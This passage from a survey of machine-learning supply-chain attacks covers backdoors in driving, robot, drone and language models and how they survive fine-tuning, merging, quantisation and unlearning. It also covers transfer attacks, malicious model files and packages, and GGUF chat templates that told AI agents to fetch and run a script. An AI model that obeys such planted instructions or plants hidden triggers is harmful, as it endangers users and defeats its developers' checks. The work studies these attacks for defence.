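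Two further tasks used depth-camera images and a trigger that could appear in them, with success rates of 92.3% and 93.2%, still in simulation. Rathbun and colleagues then ran the trained agents on physical robots. When the trigger was present, a small wheeled robot that normally gave way at an intersection accelerated into another robot, and a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. The hardware evidence consists of videos and speed recordings, so the percentages apply only to the simulations.

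The tampering would be hard to find during training, because developers often vary a simulator's images and physics to prepare the agent for the real world, and a few odd steps would look like part of that variation. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators whose code the developer can inspect. The simulator generates the data as training runs, so a check on the training data alone would have little to examine, and the developer needs to establish where the simulator came from.

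### Traffic cones and landing pads

Lane detection finds the lane boundaries in a camera image so that the car can stay between them. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, considered a threat from labelling companies, in which the attacker can alter a small share of the training images but doesn't know which detection method the developer will use.

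The trigger was two traffic cones, one upright and one on its side, close together in the next lane near the boundary. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers found no example of this arrangement in the usual driving datasets. In the simpler version of the attack, they added the cones to some images and redrew the lane boundary in the wrong direction. With less than 3% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time on a public dataset. They also tested the attack on two physical driverless vehicles, using real cones. One vehicle crossed its lane and hit a roadside bush.

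A reviewer of the poisoned images could notice the wrong boundaries, so Han and colleagues designed a second version to pass inspection. Because training software normally shrinks images to a standard size first, they altered the pixels so that the full-size image showed, say, a right-hand bend with a correct label and no cones, while the shrunken image showed a left-hand bend with the cones. The model therefore trained on an image with the wrong label. Reviewing the resized images should expose the trick, but these are different files from the ones the supplier delivered.

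To work as a trigger, cones have to be in the right place and look right from a moving car. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) loosens that requirement with a trigger based on mud spots of varying shapes. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses an image generator to make triggers that blend into the road scene. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the way nearby cars move. The driving agents learn from recorded driving, and their training includes patterns that nearly match the trigger so that only the exact pattern sets off the backdoor.

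*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which predicts how a driving scene will develop. The trigger is a particular rider appearing in four consecutive frames. In response, an unpoisoned system planned to move left, while the backdoored one planned to drive straight on. The test examined only the planned path, and no real or simulated car was driven along it to see whether it would hit the rider.

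*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the runway detector. The team filmed landing pads from a drone, extracted more than 5,000 images and trained a network to recognise safe landing zones. Adding a small chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images produced a backdoor that lowered accuracy from 96.4% on clean images to 73.3% on images with the pattern. The backdoor is weak given how much of the data was poisoned, since the network still classified most of the marked pads correctly. The team tested the network on images but did not fly a drone with it. Han and colleagues' study with cones is better evidence that a painted or placed object could misdirect a vehicle.

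### Why fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place

An attacker can also plant the backdoor in a pretrained model that the victim then fine-tunes. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first systematic account of backdoors in neural networks. The image classifiers in *BadNets* worked normally unless a small pattern of pixels appeared in the picture. The subtitle of *BadNets* already placed the problem in the "machine learning model supply chain".

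Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, because clean images, like the clean text in the language-model experiments, rarely contain the trigger. Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes to the model, so whether the backdoor survives depends largely on which weights change.

Developers sometimes deliberately leave most of a downloaded network's weights unchanged. Ahmari and colleagues started from VGG16, a network trained on a large public image collection. They kept its weights fixed for the first half of training and then adjusted only its last four layers. If the downloaded network had contained a backdoor in its early layers, fine-tuning could not have changed those weights.

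Even when developers fine-tune every weight, some parts of a model change very little. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean robot model on several tasks and compared the weights before and after. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs the movements. They then trained a backdoor into only the stable parts, with a blue mug as the trigger, and fine-tuned the model on clean data as a user would.

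In simulation, the attack still scored 95.3% after fine-tuning on LIBERO. The score was 10.8% when the backdoor was in the parts of the model that change most during fine-tuning, and 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model. The score measures how much of the robot's normal success disappears when the trigger is present, with a deduction if the robot also performs worse without the trigger. It does not measure whether the robot completes a task for the attacker.

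On a physical Franka arm, the score was 79.8%, but that makes the effect sound larger than it was, because the arm was poor at the tasks to begin with. An unpoisoned model succeeded only 29.3% of the time. The poisoned model succeeded 28.3% of the time without the mug and about 5% with it. The backdoor clearly survived, but the arm was far from being a product, since it failed about 70% of the time even without an attack.

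In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) went further and made fine-tuning activate the backdoor. Their attack targets image encoders, pretrained networks that turn pictures into features for other models. The attacker chooses a trigger that should work after fine-tuning and trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together. Before releasing the encoder, the attacker trains it to stop responding to the trigger. This hides the backdoor without fully removing it, and the victim's fine-tuning on clean data reactivates it.

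In one test, the victim fine-tuned the encoder to classify satellite and aerial images, and the attacker wanted images with the trigger to be labelled "parking lot". The trigger worked on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and on 87% afterwards. Accuracy on images without the trigger was about 93%. Another test used microscope images of lymph nodes from a hospital whose data the victim hadn't used for fine-tuning. The trigger changed the result from correct to "no tumor" for 71.8% of the tumour images. A manufacturer of diagnostic software could therefore test the downloaded encoder for this backdoor, find nothing, and then activate it by fine-tuning the encoder on its own scans.

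Jin and colleagues' trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image, which an attacker would have to add somewhere between the camera and the model. That seems much harder than leaving a mug on a table as a trigger. The attacker also has to guess the victim's task and have some similar data.

Many backdoors do not survive. The rates below come from studies that measure success differently, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same study.

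| Backdoor | Model and setting | Success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, stable parts only | Robot model, simulation | 95.3% |
| Same attack | Robot model, physical arm | 79.8% |
| *BadNets*-style image patch, tested by Zhou and colleagues | Robot model, simulation | 7.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Robot model, simulation | 73.4% (86.4% before) |
| Jin and colleagues | Image encoder, aerial images | 87% (0.01% before) |
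| Older attack that relies on frozen layers, cited by Jin and colleagues | Image classifier, all layers retrained | 0% (99% before) |

Even Jin and colleagues' attack failed when the attacker misjudged the victim's data. It changed the answer on 45.2% of test images when the attacker and victim both used photographs of house numbers, but on only 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although the classes were still the digits 0 to 9. Fine-tuning on data that differs a lot from what the attacker expected may offer some protection, but a developer can't rely on it without knowing what data the attacker prepared for. An attacker could anticipate runway images without much difficulty, because LARD is public.

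### Adapters and merged models

Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of compute, so developers often train an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights that modifies a fixed base model. In LoRA, a common method, training produces a correction ΔW that developers can share as a small file. The finished model uses W + ΔW, where W is the base model's weights.

A backdoor can be in either term of that sum. If it is in W, every adapter trained on that base model is added to backdoored weights. In one test of this by Jin and colleagues, the adapter had only 2.5% as many weights as would normally change, and the backdoor worked on 55% of images afterwards. If the backdoor is in ΔW, anyone who adds the adapter to a clean base model gets it. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work in which adapters kept their normal performance while carrying a backdoor for particular words. It also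 tests whether an attacker can plant a backdoor through a sparse autoencoder, a separate component inserted at a single layer, without altering the language model.

Developers also merge models by combining their weights, for instance to get the skills of two adapters in one file:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W + \lambda_1\,\Delta W_1 + \lambda_2\,\Delta W_2$$

If ΔW₂ contains a backdoor, merging scales it by λ₂ and adds it to everything else. The trigger may stop working if λ₂ is small or if ΔW₁ happens to change the same weights in the opposite direction. But merging doesn't filter out the backdoor, and the merged file no longer shows which weights came from which supplier. Huang and colleagues combined their clean and poisoned adapters with a more elaborate merge, and point out that it left no separate adapter for a defender to remove. They had trained the two adapters to fit together, so their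 high success rate can't be used to predict what happens when a developer merges models from unrelated sources.

### Backdoors that appear after conversion

A model changes again when engineers shrink it by quantisation, which rounds the weights. If the rounded values are spaced Δ apart, rounding moves each weight by at most Δ/2. These shifts normally barely affect the output, but an attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose weights so that the shifts together create a backdoor.

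*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports backdoors that almost never succeed at the model's original 32-bit precision but succeed much more often after it is converted to 8 bits. Pruning, which also shrinks a model, by removing its smallest weights, can have the same effect. For most of the network designs in the study, removing 10% of the weights was enough to activate the backdoor reliably.

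In those experiments, the converted model still needs a triggered input to behave maliciously. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes models in which quantisation is itself the trigger, so the converted model behaves maliciously without any special input. This kind of backdoor is easier to catch, because testing the converted model would have a good chance of exposing it.

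Deleting data can activate a backdoor too. Machine unlearning techniques remove the influence of particular training examples, such as when somebody withdraws consent. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker supplies poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect. The backdoor stays dormant until the developer unlearns the cancelling examples. A hospital or fleet operator could in principle activate it by honouring deletion requests.

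### Why acceptance tests miss triggers

Before a manufacturer accepts a model, it normally runs the model on a test set that represents the conditions of use. If a proportion p of ordinary scenes happens to contain the trigger, the chance that a test set of n scenes contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a trigger appears by chance in one scene in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the trigger did appear, it would probably cause one extra failure. A model with 95% accuracy already fails on 500 of those scenes, so an engineer would have little reason to suspect that the extra one was different. Han and colleagues chose their arrangement of cones because it looked natural and did not occur in the usual datasets.

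The test results reveal almost nothing about the backdoor. Huang and colleagues' backdoored arm completed two fewer normal tasks out of 80 than the unpoisoned one, a difference that chance could easily produce, and a customer wouldn't have the unpoisoned model for comparison. A larger test set drawn from the same conditions would measure normal performance more precisely, but could still contain no trigger. A stated operational design domain doesn't help much either, because triggers such as a mug on a bench or a fallen cone beside a road are well within the conditions in which the machine should work.

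Testing a downloaded encoder before fine-tuning will miss a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, and testing before quantisation will miss one that depends on rounding. The manufacturer would need to test the exact file that goes into the machine, and repeat the test after every update.

A suspicious tester could go further and place unusual objects in front of the camera. Syeda and Elmahallawy show how an attacker might counter this test by making the backdoor depend on several conditions at once. One version requires both a slightly altered starting position and a pattern in the image. They poisoned 20% of the demonstrations for a cube-sorting task, then checked whether the model's first predicted movement matched the one the attacker intended. It matched in 79% of the test cases with both parts of the trigger and in none with only one. On a second task, a partial trigger worked about as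 often as the full one.

In another version, one word in the instruction activates the backdoor and a different word suppresses it. With the suppressing word, none of the predicted movements matched the attacker's, even though the physical trigger was present. These results come from recorded robot data. Syeda and Elmahallawy's demonstration on a physical arm followed a script and did not use a poisoned model. If the method carries over to working robots, a tester could put the right object in the right place, see the robot behave normally, and wrongly rule out the object as a trigger.

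## What an attacker gains by reading the training data

In every attack so far, the attacker changed an example, a label, the weights or a simulator. Someone who can only read the training data can't plant a backdoor, but can work out where the finished controller is likely to fail. Anyone can do this with a public dataset such as LARD, without the manufacturer knowing.

### Training a copy to attack the original

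An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Finding one is a routine calculation for an attacker who has the weights, because they reveal how changing each pixel affects the error. An attacker without them can train a substitute, a separate model for the same task, and do the calculation on that instead. For a substitute S, an input x with correct answer y, and an error measure L, the attacker computes

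$$x^{*} = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(S(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where ε limits the size of the change δ. The attacker then presents x* to the real model and hopes for the same mistake. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features. Against a physical machine, the attacker would print the change as a sticker or patch.

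Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker could craft adversarial examples without the training data. They sent inputs to an online service, trained a substitute model on its outputs, used the substitute to choose more inputs to send, and repeated the process. A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples, one hosted by Amazon 96.19%, and one hosted by Google 88.94%. Unlike a flight computer, however, those services accepted queries from anyone.

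An attacker who has the training data doesn't need to query the target model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this the most realistic threat of its kind because the attacker has no contact with the target before the attack. *SoK* (2024), a study of how attackers' knowledge affects attacks on image classifiers, found that attackers who don't know the model can use information about its training data or process to mount attacks "almost as potent" as those of attackers who do.

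An attacker can even use clean training data to build something close to a backdoor trigger. In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker trains several substitute models on data the target model also used. The attacker then combines the features that the substitutes associate most strongly with one class, such as an elephant's tusks and trunk, into a pattern that works on any image. Adding the pattern made target models choose the attacker's class 97.5% of the time on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, about 92% of the time on traffic signs, and 70.3% of the time on the larger ImageNet collection. The pattern can be visible, which probably helps. Since nobody has tampered with the data or the model, a perfect provenance record would not reveal this weakness.

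### How much the shared data helps

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the effect of shared training data from the effects of other similarities between models. They trained 60 detectors of faked face images, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then altered 2,000 fake images to fool each detector and tried the results on the other 59. They used two attacks, AutoAttack and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the substitute (the detector used to create the altered images) and the target (the detector they were tried on) had one factor in common, with the others held constant.

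| Shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Knowing the training data therefore helped a lot with one attack but only a little with the other. Shared pretraining helped with both, which matters for the many developers who start from public weights.

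Averaged over all the substitutes, AutoAttack succeeded only 7.2% of the time and Carlini-Wagner 19.5%. But for 64.5% of the images, at least one altered version fooled the target, even after the researchers excluded substitutes with the target's network design or its complete training data. To reach that rate, an attacker would have to find out which version of each image works, perhaps by testing them on a purchased copy of the product. The detectors were fairly weak at their normal task, so the figures may not carry over to a well-trained product.

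Sharing more training data with the target doesn't always help an attacker. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied the share of training images that the substitute and target models had in common from none to all. The attack's success rose strongly with the overlap on two image datasets (correlations of about 0.8) and weakly on a third, but it tended to fall on CIFAR-10, and they had no explanation for this. When they modified the attack to rely less on particular classes, success rose with the overlap on both of the datasets for which they ran the full test.

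Richards and colleagues also objected that most research unrealistically gives the attacker the model's exact training data, which someone who knows nothing about a company's model is unlikely to have. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) notes that attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution. Runway detectors built on public material may be an exception. Zouzou and colleagues named their dataset, network family and starting weights, so an outsider could train a close copy.

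*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single printed patch designed to disrupt vision-language-action models, which control robots. The main target, a model fine-tuned on all four groups of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, completed 98.25% of the tasks without the patch. A patch made using a substitute model fine-tuned on one of those groups cut this to 5.75%. When the substitute had instead learned from a different collection of robot recordings, the target still completed 40.25%. The gap suggests that an attacker gains a lot by using a substitute trained on some of the same data as the target. However, the target and both substitutes came from the same public base model, so even the weaker result doesn't show what an attacker could do without a related model.

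*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes adversarial patches that transfer from a public model to versions that others have fine-tuned for tasks unknown to the attacker. The patches create robot-like features where they appear in the image, which may cause the model to get the position of the robot's arm wrong.

Attacks on commercial cars have been much less reliable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, put published sticker attacks on stop signs and speed limit signs and drove four popular car models past them. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6%. One of the two successful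 combinations used an attack whose original paper had reported less than 20%.

The attackers in those tests had only public substitutes, but that may not be the main reason for the low rate. Wang and colleagues found that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. A sticker meant to hide a sign therefore has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once.

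A manufacturer can run transfer attacks on its own model before release. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using more than two substitute models, including at least one that closely resembles the manufacturer's model and at least one that doesn't.

### Finding what the controller has never learned

An attacker may not need adversarial examples if the data shows which situations the developer left out. In one test of a person-detecting robot from DARPA, the US military's research agency, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one carried branches to look like a tree. The system detected none of the eight. Business Insider reports that the developers had spent the previous six days training the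 system with a team of Marines, so the testers may have had a good idea of what the training data contained. The story comes from a book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre and is anecdotal.

Anyone can make a similar list for LARD 2.0. Bougacha and colleagues restricted it to good weather, partly because some of their image sources can't produce night scenes or bad weather. They also left out runways without the usual striped threshold markings. Such gaps can matter a great deal. Chigot and colleagues' detector, for example, did poorly on night photographs until they added simulated night scenes. An attacker can't control the weather but can wait for conditions the dataset leaves out, such as fog.

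A gap in the training data doesn't always cause a failure. One of Bougacha and colleagues' detectors, trained to find only runways within the stated approach limits, found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways slightly outside them. A second detector, trained on both kinds, found 7,808. With a substitute model, an attacker could check which gaps cause failures before interacting with the real system.

The manufacturer's own documentation can make this easier for an attacker. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the completeness and representativeness of datasets among the main challenges for machine learning. A manufacturer that takes this challenge seriously will write a detailed account of what its data covers, and that account needs at least as much protection as the images.

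### Seeing the acceptance test in advance

Regulators want the test set to be independent of the training data, but that achieves little if the supplier can read the test set and train on it. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and the supplier has trained it on a fraction q of the test images until it gets all of those right. Its measured accuracy will be

$$a_{\text{measured}} = a + q\,(1-a)$$

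A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 95% if half the test images had leaked, so the customer would see half as many failures as it should.

A supplier could also inflate the score without training on the test images, by trying many versions of the model and submitting the one that scores best. On a test of 1,000 scenes, the score of a 95%-accurate model varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If 20 such models made independent errors, the best would score about 1.3 points above its true accuracy on average. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same scenes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

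Advance access to the test set is more dangerous when the supplier has planted a backdoor. An ordinary test set will probably not contain the trigger, but a supplier who has read the test set can make sure that it does not.

Bougacha and colleagues put about half of LARD 2.0's airports in the training set and the other half in the test set, so that a detector can't score well by memorising the test airports. This works for researchers who keep to the split. Both halves are public, however, so an unknown supplier's detector may have been trained on the test half, and a high score there proves little. This could happen without the supplier's knowledge if the base model came from someone who trained on the whole collection. A customer would do better to test on airports that it photographed itself and never disclosed, and to replace the images once suppliers have had a chance to learn from detailed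 results.

### Recovering training records from a released model

Sometimes an attacker has the model and wants its training data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) lists three kinds of attack. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Attribute inference uses part of a person's record to deduce a sensitive detail, such as a diagnosis. Reconstruction, also called extraction, recovers the training records.

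A model can correctly guess what is in a patient's record without having memorised it, because many patients with the same illness have similar histories. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a model's results for patients in its training set with its results for other patients. They had trained the model on the hospital records of 228,508 people. When predicting the next 100 entries from part of a patient's record, it was at most 0.7 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training set. It was also no more likely to reveal that a patient had depression if that patient was in the training set.

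They also trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge can't predict such a label, so the model can only do better than guessing by memorizing it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients. A model they deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored 1.000. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for too long on a small group of its own patients could therefore create a much greater risk than the main result suggests.

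Access to similar data helps here too. *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models* (2024) describes an attack that uses a second model to recover details from scanned receipts. The attack still worked when the second model was trained without restaurant receipts, which made up about 10% of the original data. It did worse when that model was trained without any receipts from 2018, and failed when the model was trained on an entirely different set of documents. A leak of part of a confidential dataset could therefore help an attacker recover some of the rest.

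Even after names are removed from clinical data, an unusual sequence of diagnoses and treatments can identify a patient. With military data, an opponent could recover a lost drone and test whether its model was trained on images of a particular base or vehicle. A positive test would reveal something about what the other side had photographed. The results for health records are weak evidence of how well this would work on an image detector.

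### The dispute over openness

The strongest evidence for publishing datasets is that outsiders have found faults in them. Bougacha and colleagues could correct the runway coordinates from OurAirports because the database was open. The Stanford Internet Observatory found illegal images in LAION-5B, and Carlini and colleagues' study of expired domains led the maintainers of six datasets to add hashes. In a closed dataset, faults like these could remain until someone inside the company noticed them.

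Mamede and colleagues' results also weaken the case for secrecy. Their 64.5% figure excluded any substitute that had the target's complete training data, and they conclude that hiding the model and its data doesn't make a system robust.

Fenaux and colleagues tested nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers and found that it can help an attacker to know just whether the developer hardened the model, meaning trained it to resist adversarial examples. Attacks worked better when the attacker's substitute model matched the target in this respect. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 models, ordinary substitutes reduced accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points more than the best hardened substitutes. Against hardened models, hardened substitutes had an advantage of at least 4.6 points. These results concern the disclosure of defences, but Lu and colleagues' robot results suggest that disclosing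 data also helps attackers.

How much an attacker gains from reading the training data depends largely on whether they can practise on the system. Anyone can buy a popular car and test stickers on it, so keeping its training data secret may only delay an attack. An aircraft landing system is harder to obtain, and secrecy hinders an attacker more when they have only one attempt. For most manufacturers, the sensible compromise is to let independent auditors read the data under a confidentiality agreement. This provides some of the benefit of openness, although a few auditors will find fewer faults than the whole research community would.

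Once a dataset has been public, access control can't make it secret again. Copies of LARD already exist outside its makers' control, so taking down the official copy would mainly inconvenience honest users and make it harder for them to check their copies against the original.

A developer can still restrict access to everything it adds to the public data: its own recordings, the list of public images it actually used, the coverage analysis, the fine-tuned weights and the acceptance test. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that private fine-tuning data makes an attack less effective, but that the public base model is still very useful to an attacker. Controlling who can change the official copy also remains as useful as before.

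## Attacks through packages, file loaders and build systems

Even a manufacturer that keeps its recordings private opens model files and installs software that strangers wrote. Either can run code on the manufacturer's computers and gain access to the data and the model weights. The code can also copy the manufacturer's signing keys, which would let an attacker sign a tampered model that customers' checks will accept as genuine.

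### Opening a model file

Python, the language most machine-learning developers use, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and an instruction can import a function and call it. This lets a developer save a complete network, custom parts included, and load it again with one command. It also lets whoever made the file choose what code runs on the computer that loads it. Because that code runs during loading, testing the model afterwards is too late to prevent an attack, and the model may still pass every test.

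*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how popular machine-learning frameworks save and load models. The main options differ in how much of the model the file holds and how much the loader lets the file do.

| Way of sharing | What the loader accepts | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pickle | Almost any Python object | Can run any code, by design |
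| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Can run any code, by design |
| PyTorch, weights only | Arrays of numbers and simple values | The developer must get the network's code elsewhere |
| Keras in "safe mode" | Weights and a text description of the layers | Depends on how well the loader checks the description |
| Skops, for the scikit-learn library | A text description, with the user approving unusual parts | Depends on the loader and on the user |
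| ONNX | Weights and a graph built from a fixed list of operations | Code execution is unlikely, but fewer models fit |

Weights-only loading blocks the usual pickle attack because it does not import functions. The safetensors format avoids the attack by storing only arrays of numbers. But weights can't be used without the code that defines the network, and that code may also be malicious if it comes from the same untrusted source. Many Hugging Face repositories include such code, and a developer can allow it to run by setting a single option. Neither safeguard protects against a backdoor in the weights, which looks like any other set of numbers.

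Keras and Skops try to avoid the dangers of pickle by storing a description of the whole model in JSON, a plain text format. Digregorio and colleagues found three previously unknown flaws in each, all of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choosing.

The Keras flaws show why a text format isn't automatically safe. The loader turns each layer's name into a Python object. In the first flaw, the file could name a function that runs system commands, and Keras would accept it as a layer. Keras's developers responded by allowing only names from a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then found functions inside Keras that could switch safe mode off during loading. In the third flaw, Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for files in Keras's older format.

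In two of the Skops flaws, the user approved one part of the file but the loader used a different part. In the third, a Skops tool for writing documentation fell back on a pickle-based loader without warning if the file wasn't a real Skops archive.

The developers have fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary.

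A hub can add another defence by scanning uploads. Of the five hubs in the study, only Hugging Face documented any scanning. With its permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an exploit for each flaw, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and never finished checking a fourth. It labelled the other two "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the Skops format. One scanner also relied on the file extension to recognise pickles, so it missed a malicious one with an unfamiliar extension. Hugging Face also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a kind of layer that can hold custom code.

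These labels affect what people are willing to open. The same researchers, who had broken Keras's safe mode in three ways, asked 53 practitioners how comfortable they would be loading a shared Keras model. The average rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The shift is large, though the sample was small and came partly from social media.

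### How many developers use flagged models

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that scans by the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 projects. Other developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into at least 419 new ones. Ultralytics' YOLO11 had the most direct descendants, 100. It belongs to the same family as the runway detectors that Zouzou and colleagues built.

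A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious, as the harmless Keras files show. Finding a model's name in a project's code also doesn't prove that anybody runs the model. The most referenced model, for example, is one that Hugging Face made for software tests.

The loading code provides stronger evidence. Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 non-test Python files and identified about 550 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that would let the problem take effect. Most involved unsafe file formats. In 272 places, the program used a loading function that had no safeguard against the problem. In another 261, the developer had left out or switched off the function's safeguard.

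None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's hash or origin. The researchers' method picks out the most common patterns, so it could miss a check that only a few projects make, but it should have found one that was normal practice. Similarly, Datasets, a popular library for loading datasets, does not compare downloaded files with their published checksums by default.

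### Five malicious files in 3.27 million repositories

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. All five were language models in GGUF, a format people use to run models on their own computers.

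Two of the files had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software doesn't read. The attacker uploaded them with harmless chat templates, which are small scripts that format a conversation as model input. Days later, the attacker changed the templates to make the models begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The other three models had templates containing instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Attaching a program after the weights wouldn't work with Safetensors, because its loader rejects files with anything beyond the declared weights.

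The low count suggests that this kind of attack was rare on the largest public hub that day. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that loading these five files does nothing by itself. The user has to paste in the command or give an agent permission to run commands. The count therefore doesn't measure how often model files run malicious code when opened, as in pickle attacks. The scan also could not detect a backdoor in the weights.

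A scan on a single day also misses anything the hub has already removed. Two days before the scan, Hugging Face had disabled 13 malicious repositories from another campaign, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported that a fake copy of an OpenAI release came with a password-stealing program. The fake had more than 200,000 downloads before it was removed, over 80 times the total for the five GGUF models.

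At the other extreme, Protect AI had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but that category is broad enough to include harmless files. A manufacturer can't use either figure to estimate how likely its next download is to be malicious.

The 2,428 downloads are not a count of victims, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and anyone who fetched one of the first two models before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that activates it. Taking a file off the hub also doesn't remove existing copies. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an identical copy of one model file still available from Ollama, another distributor, where it had been downloaded 173 times. An attacker targeting one manufacturer needs that manufacturer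 to download the file only once.

Hubs also process untrusted files. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began when a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the company's processing pipeline.

### Packages and the pipelines that release them

A package can run code on every computer that installs it, and whoever controls the project can change that code with each update. Developers usually get Python packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where the main signs that a release is trustworthy are a familiar name and a genuine account. An attacker who steals the account can publish a release that has both.

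In 2022, an attacker compromised torchtriton, a package that PyTorch depended on, and stole SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other computers (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*).

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a package that many developers use to train and run YOLO detectors. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the attackers altered the two files that download and load models, so that a cryptocurrency miner ran before the model was ready. Malicious code in those files could also have replaced the weights as they were downloaded. Replaced weights would not cause the heavy computing use that tends to expose a miner.

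In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models from different companies. Although aircraft and cars don't need it to steer, it runs on developers' machines and servers, where it can reach the passwords and keys that protect other systems.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, which LiteLLM was using to scan its own software for security problems. Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as part of a longer campaign that had already compromised Trivy and several other software suppliers.

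FutureSearch (2026), the company that first alerted PyPI, found that one of the versions contained a file that runs automatically. The malware collected passwords and keys, but a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) attributes the attack's discovery to those crashes. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

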